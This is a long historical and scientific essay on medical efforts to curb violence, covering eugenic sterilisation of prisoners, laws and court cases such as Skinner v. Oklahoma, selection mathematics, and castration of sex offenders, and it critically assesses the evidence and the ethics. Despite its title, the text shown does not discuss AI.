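# Medical attempts to eliminate human aggression, and their lessons for AI

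## Violence as a medical problem

From the 1890s onward, doctors in many countries tried to reduce violence by altering the bodies of people who had committed it or seemed likely to. They sterilised prisoners, castrated sex offenders, cut or burned brain tissue, and gave calming drugs. Doctors or the state intended these treatments to make the person, or the person's descendants, less violent. That aim sets the treatments apart from most medicine. The patient may benefit (someone who stops attacking people may get out of a locked ward), but much of the benefit goes to others, who often request the treatment.

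Medical attempts to eliminate aggression fall into four groups. The first is eugenic sterilisation, in which doctors sterilised people to stop them passing on traits the doctors believed were inherited. The second is hormonal treatment, either by removing the testicles or by chemical castration, which uses drugs to lower or block testosterone and whose effects usually wear off. The third is psychosurgery, brain surgery whose main purpose is to change behaviour or emotion. Surgeons at first made large cuts and later targeted small areas deep in the brain. The newest form, deep brain stimulation, sends a steady train of electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, and doctors can adjust it or switch it off. The fourth group is drugs, especially antipsychotics, which pharmacologists developed for psychosis but which also sedate or slow people who don't have it.

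A short chronology:

- 1899: Harry Sharp, a prison doctor in Indiana, begins performing vasectomies on inmates.
- 1929: Denmark passes a law that allows doctors to castrate sex offenders.
- 1935: The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the neurosurgeon Almeida Lima begin frontal lobotomy, which cuts the fibres connecting the front of the brain with deeper regions.
- 1950s: Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, reaches mental hospitals, and lobotomy goes into steep decline.
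- 1963: The Japanese surgeon Hirotaro Narabayashi and colleagues publish 60 cases of amygdalotomy, the destruction of part of the amygdala, a small structure in each temporal lobe involved in fear and rage.
- 1999: A Belgian team reports deep brain stimulation for a psychiatric illness, obsessive-compulsive disorder.
- 2026: Governments and surgeons are still extending two of the four families, hormones and brain surgery.

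In England and Wales, ministers want to expand voluntary treatment with libido-suppressing drugs to 20 prisons. An expert who has evaluated the programme estimated that doctors would consider 3,750 current prisoners for treatment, according to The Guardian's *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* (2026). Singapore's home affairs minister told parliament in September that his government was also open to chemical castration, but he called the evidence inconclusive, according to Xinhua's *Singapore open to considering chemical castration to deter sex crimes* (2026).

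Sociologists call it medicalisation when people come to treat a moral, legal or social problem as a medical one. A doctor treating violence tries to find what is wrong with the person and correct it, rather than establish what they did and choose a fitting penalty, as a court would. A prison sentence usually has an end date, whereas a treatment can go on until the doctor thinks it has worked. People tend to stop blaming the violent person, which can be a mercy, but that person can also lose some of the protections of a trial.

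The Boston neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin went further than most in treating violence as a medical problem. They argued that for young offenders with diseased brains who had passed a critical stage of development, changing the environment would no longer help, and drugs or, as a last resort, surgery would do better. This account comes from *Violence, mental illness, and the brain* (Faria, 2013), by a retired neurosurgeon who is evidently sympathetic to them. The Singaporean case shows that medicalisation can be incomplete, since the minister said the government would consider the drugs if they proved effective in reducing crime rates, regardless of the offender's health.

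### What "aggression" covers

*Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* defines aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the intention of causing harm that the other person wants to avoid. Violence is severe physical aggression. Because the definition requires intent to harm, a dentist who hurts a patient is not being aggressive, and neither is someone whose arm strikes a nurse during a convulsion.

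Psychologists usually divide aggression by motive. Reactive aggression is an angry response to provocation or threat, and it activates the fight-or-flight system. Proactive aggression is planned for gain, and bodily arousal stays low, according to *Maladaptive Aggression*. The distinction is useful, but *Measuring proactive-instrumental aggression in adolescents and young adults* notes that the two forms rarely occur independently. For example, a man who is insulted on Monday and returns with a knife on Friday is both angry and prepared.

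Even with the split, the word "aggression" covers acts that have little in common. One of Mark and Ervin's patients, "Julia S", had epilepsy after a childhood brain infection and stabbed a stranger in a theatre just after a seizure. Robbery also counts as aggression, and *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* gives a range from shouting or pushing to homicide. *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters* measured both types of aggression among demonstrators in the Hong Kong protests, though explaining a riot only by the rioters' temperaments would leave out the politics. The word also extends to patients who are mainly a nuisance to the people looking after them. In India, the surgeon B. Ramamurthi reported brain operations on more than 600 people and listed "wandering tendency" among the grounds for choosing them. In its review *Understanding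 and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994), the US National Research Council asked what the Western equivalent of that could be.

So aggression, unlike malaria, is not a single condition. A drug that prevents seizures might have helped Julia S but would do nothing to prevent robbery. A treatment that dampens arousal should reduce reactive aggression more than proactive aggression, since a planned crime needs little arousal. When a doctor reports that "aggression" improved in a mixed group of patients, it is hard to know which kind improved.

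### Degeneracy, testosterone and the rage circuit

Three theories lay behind most of the treatments. The oldest attributed crime, insanity, drunkenness and low intelligence to a single inherited defect, degeneracy, which ran through certain families and grew worse with each generation. Its supporters drew up family trees full of convicts and paupers, but a family tree cannot separate inheritance from upbringing, because relatives also share a house, an income and a reputation with the local police. The promised benefit was also a generation away, so any failure would appear too late to discredit the people who acted on the theory. Genes do have some influence on both reactive and proactive aggression, but not through a single defect that a surgeon could remove from a population.

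The case that testosterone drives male violence began with evidence from animals, since castration and hormone supplements change aggression in several species. But fights and contests also briefly raise testosterone, and *Stress, hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis, and aggression* treats the question of cause as unresolved. In men, the link between aggression and ordinary testosterone levels is very weak. *Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Geniole and colleagues that found a somewhat stronger link with short-term changes in the hormone, but neither link in women. The analysis relied mostly on people's own reports of their behaviour.

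Large doses of anabolic steroids increased self-reported aggression in healthy men, according to *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, which pooled 12 trials with 562 men. But in a trial described in *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly*, men who lacked testosterone became less angry and no more aggressive when doctors gave it to them. This evidence suggests that lowering an ordinary man's testosterone would do little to calm his temper. Sexual drive is a separate question, and the British programme for sex offenders does not rely on hormones alone to address it. Prisoners also receive psychiatric help aimed at other causes of offending, such as a desire for power and control, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*.

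The theory of a rage circuit owes most to an operation on a monkey called Aurora, who was so vicious that another professor had given her away. In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, was studying where the drug mescaline acts in the brain. It made monkeys chew and lick, and he suspected that it acted on a spot in the temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. On 7 December 1936 his colleague Paul Bucy removed much of Aurora's left temporal lobe. The next morning she was tame, and Klüver telephoned Bucy to ask what he had done to her.

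Nahm and Pribram tell this story in *Heinrich Klüver* but doubt it, because losing one temporal lobe has little visible effect. They suspect that the change followed a second operation on the other side. The experimenters themselves, however, reported in Klüver and Bucy's *Preliminary Analysis of Functions of the Temporal Lobes in Monkeys* (1939) that some animals grew tamer after losing one lobe, although the full set of symptoms appeared only after the loss of both. The monkeys went on smacking their lips, so the mescaline idea failed.

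Tameness was one of five symptoms. The monkeys could also see objects but seemed not to know what they were, put everything in their mouths, reacted to every passing sight, and became more sexually active. They had lost fear along with anger. *Understanding Emotions* describes how monkeys without a working amygdala will walk up to a snake again after it has bitten them. Such an animal is calm largely because it no longer recognizes danger, and a surgeon who wanted only the calm had no reason to expect it without other effects.

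Surgeons still took up the finding. In 1937 the anatomist James Papez had proposed that emotion arises in a loop of connected structures deep in the brain, part of what became known as the limbic system. Later experimenters narrowed the search within the temporal lobe and came to focus mainly on the amygdala. Salcedo-Moreno, Peralta-Pizza and colleagues (2024) report in *The amygdala as a therapeutic target for aggressive and disruptive behaviors* that the monkey work and Papez's loop together led Narabayashi to try amygdalotomy on people.

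The theory had some basis. In rodents, cells in one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, become more active immediately before an attack. *Neurobiology of Aggression* calls this part the "hypothalamic attack area". But in *From lobotomy to connectomics*, González, Rumià and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single emotional centre in favour of interacting networks. Upbringing also matters. *Experiments by Klüver and Bucy*, from How Emotions Are Made, describes macaques that lost the amygdala at two weeks old, grew up with their mothers in small groups, and developed largely normal behaviour. Finding cells that can set off an attack in a mouse also doesn't show how many violent people have anything wrong with the equivalent cells.

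### How doctors test a treatment

A plausible theory does not show that a treatment works. Most of the evidence in this field comes from case series, which are reports on treated patients with no comparison group. The National Research Council looked at three series of brain operations for violence or sexual offending, ranging from 14 to more than 600 patients. All three reported favourable results, but none had an untreated group or an independent assessment of the results.

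Such reports can make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose a patient averages four assaults a month, with monthly counts of two, five, three, four, two and then eight. After the month with eight, the staff have had enough and the doctor treats him. If the treatment does nothing, the best guess for the next month is still four. But if the count does fall from eight to four, the doctor will conclude that the treatment has halved the violence.

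This is regression to the mean. People picked at their worst tend to be nearer their average later, whether or not they are treated. Francis Galton first described it after noticing that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. If the assaults occur at random around an average of four a month (a Poisson distribution), the month after one with eight assaults will be better 95% of the time. Some researchers call a patient a "responder" if the score drops by more than 30%, which here means five assaults or fewer. About 79% of patients on the useless treatment would qualify. Troy (2020) warns in *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* that the error is worst when a study admits only people with extreme scores, and studies of treatments for violence nearly always do that. If the doctor had averaged all six months before treatment, the starting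 figure would have been four, and there would have been no improvement to report.

*Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation* (Gouveia, Germann and colleagues, 2023) used the same 30% threshold. Of 33 patients with severe aggression who had received deep brain stimulation, 91% were responders, and the average improvement was 75%. Regression to the mean alone is a poor explanation for improvement this large, especially since the patients' aggression had persisted through many drugs, and long-lasting severity falls back much less than one bad month does. Still, the ratings came from parents or caregivers who knew about the operation and had reason to hope it would work. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement the stimulation caused.

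A comparison group accounts for regression to the mean only if its members resemble the treated patients. If surgeons choose patients with devoted families or milder disabilities, the treated group may do better for that reason, which is called selection bias. A randomised controlled trial assigns treatment at random, so such differences tend to even out between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure.

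Patients in the comparison group often get a placebo, a dummy treatment, because expectation changes how people feel and what they report. In a 1994 Finnish trial that Chegeni and colleagues tabulated, nine men took testosterone, nine took a placebo and nine took nothing. The placebo group reported the most irritability and anger, presumably because they thought they had taken the hormone. Ideally a trial is also double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people rating them know who got which treatment.

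Reported success rates also depend on the length of follow-up and on who drops out. Narabayashi's team reported marked improvement in 85% of their 60 patients. Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues note that only 40 had long-term follow-up, and that 67% of those, roughly 27 people, were still better after about three years. The true figure for all 60 could be anywhere from 45%, if all 20 missing patients had relapsed, to 78%, if all had stayed well.

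Blinding is hard in brain surgery, because a placebo operation means opening a patient's skull without treating them. It is easier with stimulation, because doctors can implant the electrodes and leave the current off for a while without telling the patient or the raters. *Deep brain stimulation of the basolateral amygdala*, a trial protocol, describes a randomised, blinded design with staggered timing for treating combat-related post-traumatic stress. Surgeons have been slower to adopt blinded designs for aggression. *From Confinement to Autonomy* (Barcelo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes one 17-year-old, whom the team assessed before the implant and a year later.

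Prevention is even harder to test. If a doctor treats someone who has not yet hurt anybody, and that person never does, the treatment may have worked, or the person may have been wrongly flagged as dangerous (a false positive). To test the treatment, researchers would have to flag a second group by the same method and leave it untreated for comparison.

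## Sterilising prisoners to prevent inherited crime

Harry Sharp performed his first vasectomies to stop prisoners masturbating, not to prevent crime. He was the physician at the Indiana Reformatory in Jeffersonville, a prison for young men. On 11 October 1899 he cut the sperm ducts of a 19-year-old inmate who had asked for castration because he could not control the habit. A few days later the patient complained that Sharp had done nothing for him. Sharp told him to wait, and after about three weeks he stopped masturbating. In a 1907 address to the National Prison Association, *Rendering Sterile of Confirmed Criminals and Mental Defectives*, Sharp said the patient then gained 22 pounds in sixty days and did better at school.

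The operation itself seems unlikely to have done this. A vasectomy blocks sperm but leaves the testicles making hormones, which Sharp considered its greatest advantage over castration. He also conceded that the young man still felt desire. A patient who is treated at his worst, and whose doctor keeps assuring him that the treatment will work, may well improve anyway. The story also changed over time. Mondt's *An Act to Prevent Procreation of Confirmed Criminals* cites a 1937 interview in which the same patient needed a second treatment and took up to six months to stop.

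He recommended the operation to other inmates, and Sharp performed 76 in a little over a year. Sharp recalled that it occurred to him only then that vasectomy would also be a good way to stop "defective" people having children. The only evidence he offered that their defects were hereditary was his claim that people had recognised this for centuries.

Nobody knows how many men Sharp sterilised. He reported 223 in 1907 and around 500 in a 1909 pamphlet. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007) cites a historian who counted only 120 state-funded operations between 1907 and 1909, and the University of Vermont's *Eugenics/Eugenic Sterilizations in Indiana* gives a range of 175 to 800 for the total. Some of these counts start in 1899 and others in 1907. Official records are scarce, and much of the other evidence depends on Sharp's word.

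The same goes for consent. Sharp said that 217 of the 223 had asked for the operation. He took the silence of former inmates as proof that they had no complaint, since they were "a class that would rather make trouble". A citizen objected in a 1909 letter to the governor that it is easy to get a man's consent when you have him in your power for two to fourteen years, and that a burglar can also get consent by holding a torch to his victim's feet.

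At least one inmate, Eddie Millard, resisted. He arrived at the reformatory in 1907 with a conviction for petty larceny. Sharp asked him many questions and then said, "I think we shall cut your cords." Millard refused and fought in the operating room, but Sharp sterilised him anyway, according to *Confronting eugenics* (O'Reilly, 2007). Millard complained to the governor's office. The biography *Harry Clay Sharp (1870–1940)* notes that the complaint had little effect because the operation was legal by then.

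### Indiana's law of 1907

Sharp and the reformatory's superintendent, W. H. Whittaker, had failed to get a sterilisation bill through the legislature in 1905. Their second attempt succeeded, and on 9 March 1907 Indiana enacted the world's first eugenic sterilisation law. The Indiana State Library's *The Eugenics Law is Signed by Governor Hanly* quotes its preamble, which gave heredity "a most important part" in passing on crime and severe intellectual disability. It applied to "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" in state institutions. Indiana already defined a confirmed criminal as anyone with three felony convictions.

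The prison doctor and the board of managers first picked out an inmate. Two outside surgeons, paid up to three dollars each, then examined him with the same prison doctor. If this committee and the board agreed that "procreation is inadvisable" and that his mental condition would probably not improve, the surgeons could operate. The inmate had no hearing and could not appeal.

Indiana's attorney general, James Bingham, objected to this at the meeting where Sharp spoke. He accepted sterilising criminals, but he thought a court should impose it as part of the sentence, and only for crimes where it made sense. He doubted it would help with a robber, for example. Sharp replied that the law was "simply a medical measure" and not a punishment. Horace Read, the doctor and legislator who had steered the bill through the House, added that it would be unsafe to give the courts this power. Medicalisation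 was useful here because calling the operation a treatment removed the need for a trial. Whittaker weakened the claim that it was not a punishment by telling the same meeting that one aim of the law was to deter crime.

The next governor, Thomas Marshall, doubted that the law was constitutional and perhaps also doubted the idea behind it, since he pardoned twice as many prisoners as his predecessor. Sharp met him in the spring of 1909 to argue for the law. Marshall agreed not to challenge it in court but stopped the operations, partly by threatening the funding of any institution that continued them. The law remained in place but unused until a later governor, James Goodrich, arranged a test case involving an inmate named Warren Wallace Smith.

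Smith won his case in *Williams v. Smith* (1921). The Indiana Supreme Court held that the law denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, because he could not cross-examine the experts, bring his own, or dispute that he belonged to one of the classes in the law. The court deliberately left open whether the operation was cruel, and it did not consider whether crime was hereditary. Legislators could therefore keep the policy by fixing the procedure, which they did in 1927.

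### The evidence for inherited crime

The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso gave the idea of inherited crime much of its scientific prestige. From 1876 he argued that many offenders were "born criminals", throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution whom an examiner could recognise by physical signs such as a heavy jaw or jutting ears. Lombroso measured many prisoners but seldom compared them properly with similar people outside prison. Charles Goring, an English prison doctor, made that comparison in *The English Convict* (1913), using measurements of about 3,000 convicts, and found no criminal type. He also found that convicts were less intelligent on average, which he attributed to heredity. His work therefore undermined Lombroso's theory but supported the idea that inherited low intelligence led to crime, which eugenicists preferred.

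Supporters of sterilising prisoners believed that crime came from "feeblemindedness", a label for people whom doctors or teachers judged to have low intelligence. Their main evidence was family pedigrees. In Indianapolis, the minister Oscar McCulloch traced a group of poor families that he named the Tribe of Ishmael, and he concluded that each child returned to the same life because of heredity. An archivist, Robert Horton, later compared McCulloch's notes with other records. McCulloch had described one man, Robert Ross, as a person of low cunning who had seduced all his daughters. A local charity had recorded that Ross was "very industrious" and sober, and his employer and his minister both agreed.

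American eugenicists collected many such pedigrees at the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island, under the biologist Charles Davenport. If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the investigators assumed that both carried a hidden gene for it. They then searched the family's history for relatives they could describe as feebleminded, often from a few words in a record, so any family with one affected child could confirm the theory. In 1913 the British statistician David Heron criticised this work for bias, carelessness and self-contradiction (Allen, 2011, *Eugenics and Modern Biology*). Heron was himself a keen eugenicist who feared that bad research would discredit the cause.

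The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan made a more basic objection in 1925, that nobody could say one gene caused feeblemindedness when nobody had defined where it began and ended. He also pointed out that pedigrees mix inheritance with upbringing. Davenport's own publications illustrate the danger of confusing heredity with environment. In 1916 he produced pedigrees for pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, and in 1919 he attributed the love of the sea in naval officers' families to a recessive gene.

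Competent critics objected publicly and early. The American Medical Association seems never to have had a policy on eugenics, although several of its presidents belonged to the movement. In 1936, nearly three decades after Indiana's law, the association's report found very little scientific basis for limiting conception on eugenic grounds.

### How slowly selection works

If the eugenicists had been right that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness, the condition would have appeared only in people who inherited two copies of the faulty gene, one from each parent. People with one copy would have been carriers, who are unaffected but can pass the gene on.

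Let q be the faulty share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners at random with respect to the trait, a fraction q² of them are affected and 2q(1−q) are carriers. Now sterilise every affected person before they have children. The next generation comes only from carriers and non-carriers, and the faulty share falls to q(1−q)/(1−q²), which simplifies to q/(1+q). After n generations of this it is:

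q/(1+nq)

With q = 0.1, one person in a hundred is affected, and halving q takes 10 generations, or around 250 years. With q = 0.01, one person in ten thousand is affected, and halving q takes 100 generations. Progress is slow because sterilisation stops only affected people from passing on the gene, and they hold just a fraction q of its copies. At q = 0.1, the other 90% are in carriers, whom nobody at the time could identify.

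The mathematics behind this dates from 1908, but in 1912 Davenport still promised that one generation of segregation would reduce "the crop of defectives" to "practically nothing". The American geneticist Edward East pointed out the problem in 1917. The same year, Reginald Punnett of Cambridge calculated that going from one affected person in 100 to one in 1,000 would take 22 generations. The next tenfold reduction would take 68 generations and the one after that 216, for a total of about 8,000 years.

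Both men favoured eugenics. So did the statistician Ronald Fisher, who answered Punnett in 1924 using the same formula. With q starting at 0.1, the number of people affected falls by 17.4% after one generation and by just over 40% after three. Fisher also argued that affected people tend to marry each other, which would make the decline faster. He was right about the arithmetic. If a trait is common, selection reduces it most in the first few generations, and a government might reasonably care more about the next fifty years than the next 8,000.

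Britain's Eugenics Society, then campaigning to legalise voluntary sterilisation, built its case around Fisher's figure. Its president asked him for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was harder than they supposed. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the plan went wrong. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist with long experience of these patients, said that only about one in twenty had parents with the same diagnosis. Sterilising every diagnosed person could therefore prevent at most 5% of cases. Under Punnett's and Fisher's assumptions, 19% of patients should have had at least one affected parent. Many affected parents may never have been diagnosed, but a programme for diagnosed people would have missed them too. By the end of 1930 the Society had dropped Fisher's figure from its pamphlet, and Parliament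 rejected its bill the following year.

Sterilising the carriers as well would have solved the numerical problem, but it would have meant sterilising an absurd number of people. The geneticist Lionel Penrose estimated in a lecture that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect (Penrose, 1946).

There is little sign that the mathematics ended the policy. Diane Paul, in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, found no committed eugenicist who changed sides because of it. Eugenicists stopped promising to eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two and set a lower target. The American geneticist Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the slowness of selection to the public, still thought in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain". That position is consistent if sterilising someone does no harm, and the argument with Jennings was really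 about that harm.

### From prisoners to patients

After Indiana, 31 more states passed sterilisation laws, and doctors sterilised about 64,000 Americans under them. Very few of these people were prisoners. A national count up to the start of 1921 listed 3,233 operations, only 130 of them on people classed as criminals, so it must have missed most of Sharp's operations. The standard total for Indiana is 2,424, including 1,751 people whom the state classed as mentally deficient, 667 whom it classed as mentally ill, and six others.

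One reason was that prisoners had some chance of winning in court. In *Davis v. Berry* (1914), a federal court hearing a challenge to Iowa's law objected that the proceedings were private and that the prisoner learned of the decision only when ordered to submit to the operation. Patients had less success in court. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, Virginia's plan to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Indiana's new law, passed the same year, provided for a hearing and a right of appeal, and did not cover criminals.

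The hearings were often a formality. In May 1943 the trustees of the state school at Fort Wayne asked a woman of 28 whether she wanted the operation, and she said no. When they asked whether she would like to have it so that she could go home, she said, "Yes, I'll take anything to go home." The school was short of money in the Depression and wanted to release people, and officials preferred to sterilise them first. Paul thinks the same calculation helps explain why compulsory sterilisation spread abroad in the 1930s, well after its scientific faults were known.

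Germany went furthest. In July 1933 the Nazi government passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people with conditions it considered hereditary, including feeblemindedness, schizophrenia, epilepsy and severe alcoholism. Special courts, each with one judge and two doctors, heard the cases, and doctors sterilised roughly 400,000 people. The law did not list crime as grounds for sterilisation, but the courts stretched feeblemindedness to cover many people whom officials merely thought antisocial. A second law, in November 1933, allowed judges to order the castration of some sex offenders. German geneticists backed the programme, which *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes as opening the path to mass murder.

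### Skinner v. Oklahoma

In 1935 Oklahoma passed a law that allowed the state to sterilise anyone sentenced to prison there after a third conviction for a felony "involving moral turpitude". The state chose to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. He had a jury trial, which Indiana had never offered, but the judge let the jurors decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health. They decided that it would not, and Oklahoma's supreme court upheld the sterilisation order by five votes to four.

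Like Skinner, George Winkler, an inmate at McAlester, resisted sterilisation. According to his account in *Prisoner No. 28702 and the Federation*, he was preparing his own test case, and an officer of the Federation of Catholic Physicians' Guilds sent him arguments against sterilisation.

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Oklahoma's sterilisation law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it exempted some crimes, among them embezzlement, tax offences and political offences. Justice William Douglas compared a stranger who takes more than $20 from a shop's till with a clerk who takes the same amount from the employer. Both are felons and face the same prison terms, but the state could sterilise the stranger after three convictions and could never sterilise the clerk, however much he stole. Oklahoma did not try to argue that a tendency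 to steal is inherited while a tendency to embezzle is not. Douglas called procreation one of the basic civil rights and held that courts must apply "strict scrutiny" to any distinction a state makes in whom it sterilises, because a mistake could not be undone.

Chief Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result but found Douglas's reasoning strange. Oklahoma might in principle have met Douglas's objection by sterilising embezzlers too. Stone objected that Skinner had never had a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not inheritable, even though no scientist could say that habitual offenders' tendencies generally were. This seems the stronger argument, because the operation was justified only by an untested claim about Skinner's biology. Justice Robert Jackson accepted both grounds and added that there were limits to the biological experiments a majority may conduct on a minority,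 even a minority of criminals, but he did not say what those limits were.

The court did not decide whether sterilisation was a cruel punishment or whether a state could ever sterilise criminals on better evidence. It also did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*, which Stone cited to show that a state could sterilise people after a proper inquiry. Institutions continued to sterilise people. Indiana sterilised 1,193 people between 1943 and 1963, almost as many as in all the years before, and repealed its laws only in 1974. According to the Indiana State Library, the last forced sterilisation in the United States took place in Oregon in 1981.

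### What genes contribute to antisocial behaviour

The eugenicists were right that heredity matters. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing how closely identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, resemble each other with how closely fraternal twins do, who share about half of the genes that vary. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies in 2002 and put the heritability of antisocial behaviour at about 41%. Most of the rest came from experiences that family members do not share.

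Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing more directly than any pedigree. In 1984, Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues reported on more than 14,000 Danish adoptees. Among sons with no convicted parent, biological or adoptive, 13.5% had a conviction. The figure was 14.7% if only an adoptive parent had one, and 20% if only a biological parent did. The researchers found a biological link for property crime but did not detect one for violence. Four out of five sons of a convicted biological parent had no conviction, so a policy of preventing such births to reduce crime would mostly have prevented the births of people who were never convicted.

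Studies that read DNA directly have found a much smaller genetic contribution. In 2022, Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues combined genetic data on about 85,000 people and found that the common variants they measured accounted for roughly 8% of the differences in antisocial behaviour. The gap between 8% and 41% may come from rare variants that such studies miss, or from twin studies overstating the role of genes. In either case, the genetic influence is spread over many variants with tiny effects rather than concentrated in one defect, such as the extra Y chromosome that some researchers later suspected.

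This makes selection slower than Punnett's figures suggest. Suppose that antisocial behaviour is a matter of degree, that inherited genetic differences account for about a third of the variation, and that a state sterilises the most antisocial 1% of every generation before they have any children. By a standard calculation, the share of people as antisocial as those sterilised would fall from 1% to about 0.965% in a generation. Around 95% of such people would still be born, because neither of their parents was antisocial enough to be sterilised. A real programme would achieve less, since many offenders have children before they are convicted. By comparison, the rate of violent crime in the United States roughly halved between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

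In 2025 at least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering scores for the expected intelligence of embryos from fertility treatment, which parents could use to choose among them. A similar score for antisocial behaviour would be weak. If it explained 1% of the differences between people, choosing the best of five embryos would shift the expected result by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for any parent to notice. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist whom O'Reilly interviewed, would reserve the word eugenics for coercive state programmes. The obstetrician Peter Marcus thought that social pressure on parents could have a similar effect to coercion, and might be more dangerous because it looked like a personal right.

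## Castration and hormone-suppressing drugs for sex offenders

Harry Sharp preferred vasectomy to castration because it left a man's hormones alone, but the doctors who castrated sex offenders did it to remove those hormones. They believed an excessive sexual drive caused sexual crime, and that removing the testicles, which make nearly all of a man's testosterone, would stop it. Thibaut, Cosyns and colleagues (2020), in *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry (WFSBP) 2020 guidelines*, trace the first therapeutic operation to Switzerland in 1892. The patient had an intellectual disability, pain in his testicles and what his doctors considered too much interest in sex.

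Denmark's 1929 law was the first to permit surgical castration for sex offenders. The government wanted to protect the public from repeat rapists, but a man could also apply if he feared his sex drive would lead him to commit a crime. By 1944 Germany, Norway, Finland, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and Sweden had similar laws. Danish surgeons castrated about 1,100 people up to 1973. In Germany, the Nazi state castrated at least 2,800 sex offenders by force between 1934 and 1944, and West German surgeons castrated another 800 under a voluntary scheme between 1955 and 1977. Most of Europe abandoned the practice in the early 1970s, though Germany and the Czech Republic still allow it in some cases.

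### What happened to the castrated men

*The Impact of Surgical Castration on Sexual Recidivism Risk* (Weinberger, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2005) collects the main follow-up studies. Recidivism here means a new sexual offence.

| Castrated men | Number followed | Sexual recidivism | Men not castrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, 1929–59 | 900 | 1.1% | no comparison |
| Norway | 102 | 2.9% | no comparison |
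| Germany, 1934–44 | 1,036 | 2.3% | 39.1% of 685 |
| Switzerland | 121 | 7.4% | 52% of 50 |
| West Germany, 1970–80 | 99 | 3% | 46% of 35 |
| Denmark, violent offenders | 21 | 10% | 36% of 22 |
| California, from 1937 | 60 | 0% | no comparison |

No psychological treatment has come close to these results, but they probably overstate the effect of castration, partly because many of the men were unlikely to reoffend anyway. Of the 900 Danes, 18% had never committed a sex crime and another 40% had committed only one. The Norwegian researcher classed 7% of his full sample as sexual deviates. About three quarters had an intellectual disability or schizophrenia, and in two thirds of cases somebody else had asked for the operation. Of 40 Californians whose histories survive, 24 had no earlier offence of any kind. Even without castration, most convicted sex offenders are not convicted of another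 sex crime. In 2005, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled studies of about 19,000 sex offenders and found that 13.7% had reoffended sexually after five or six years.

Studies that have a comparison group often use men who refused castration. The 50 Swiss refusers seem to have drunk more and come from more troubled families than the men who accepted, and alcohol often played a part in the refusers' new offences. Men who volunteer for castration may also be unusually determined to stop offending. The reoffending rates cover only men whom the authorities had released, possibly under closer supervision than the others.

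Age matters too, because sexual offending declines as men get older. Just over half of the 40 Californians were 45 or older, and some studies followed men for decades. Without a comparison group of the same age, researchers will attribute some of the effects of ageing to surgical castration.

One of Weinberger and colleagues' criticisms seems weaker. They suspect that the uncastrated Germans were less dangerous to begin with, since 84% of the castrated men had at least two earlier sexual convictions while only 39.1% of the uncastrated men reoffended. But this compares past convictions with reoffending after release. If the uncastrated men really were less dangerous, the study would also understate the effect of castration.

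The best of these studies is the West German one from the 1970s. It compared men who had applied for castration and undergone it with men who had applied but withdrew or were turned down by a commission. Men in both groups had faced about three sexual charges on average. The researchers left out 5 castrated men and 18 others, for reasons such as losing track of them. Even if all 5 castrated men had reoffended and none of the 18 others had, the reoffending rates would be 8% for the castrated men and 30% for the others. That gap is hard to explain unless castration had an effect, although men who withdraw an application may differ from men who go through with it. Castration probably reduces sexual reoffending substantially among men like these, but nobody knows by how much.

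Surgical castration doesn't reliably abolish sexual function. Five years after surgery, a third of the West German men aged 30 to 44 could still have some sexual activity, mostly with intensive stimulation. In a laboratory study of older men castrated for prostate cancer, four of eight had erections while watching an erotic film. In the Danish group of violent offenders, the two men who reoffended did so more than 15 years after surgery, once their doctors had given them testosterone.

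The operation also did lasting harm. Doctors examined 60 Swiss men and found that 49 had osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones. About a third of those interviewed said they were miserable and complained of depression, irritability and isolation. Yet 71% were content with their decision, many because it had kept them out of confinement or weakened a drive they disliked.

### How the drugs work

In men, testosterone production begins when the hypothalamus releases pulses of gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH). This makes the pituitary gland beneath it release luteinising hormone into the blood, which makes cells in the testicles produce testosterone. Testosterone acts on receptors in the brain, spinal cord and penis. It also slows hormone release from the hypothalamus and pituitary, so a high level reduces further production.

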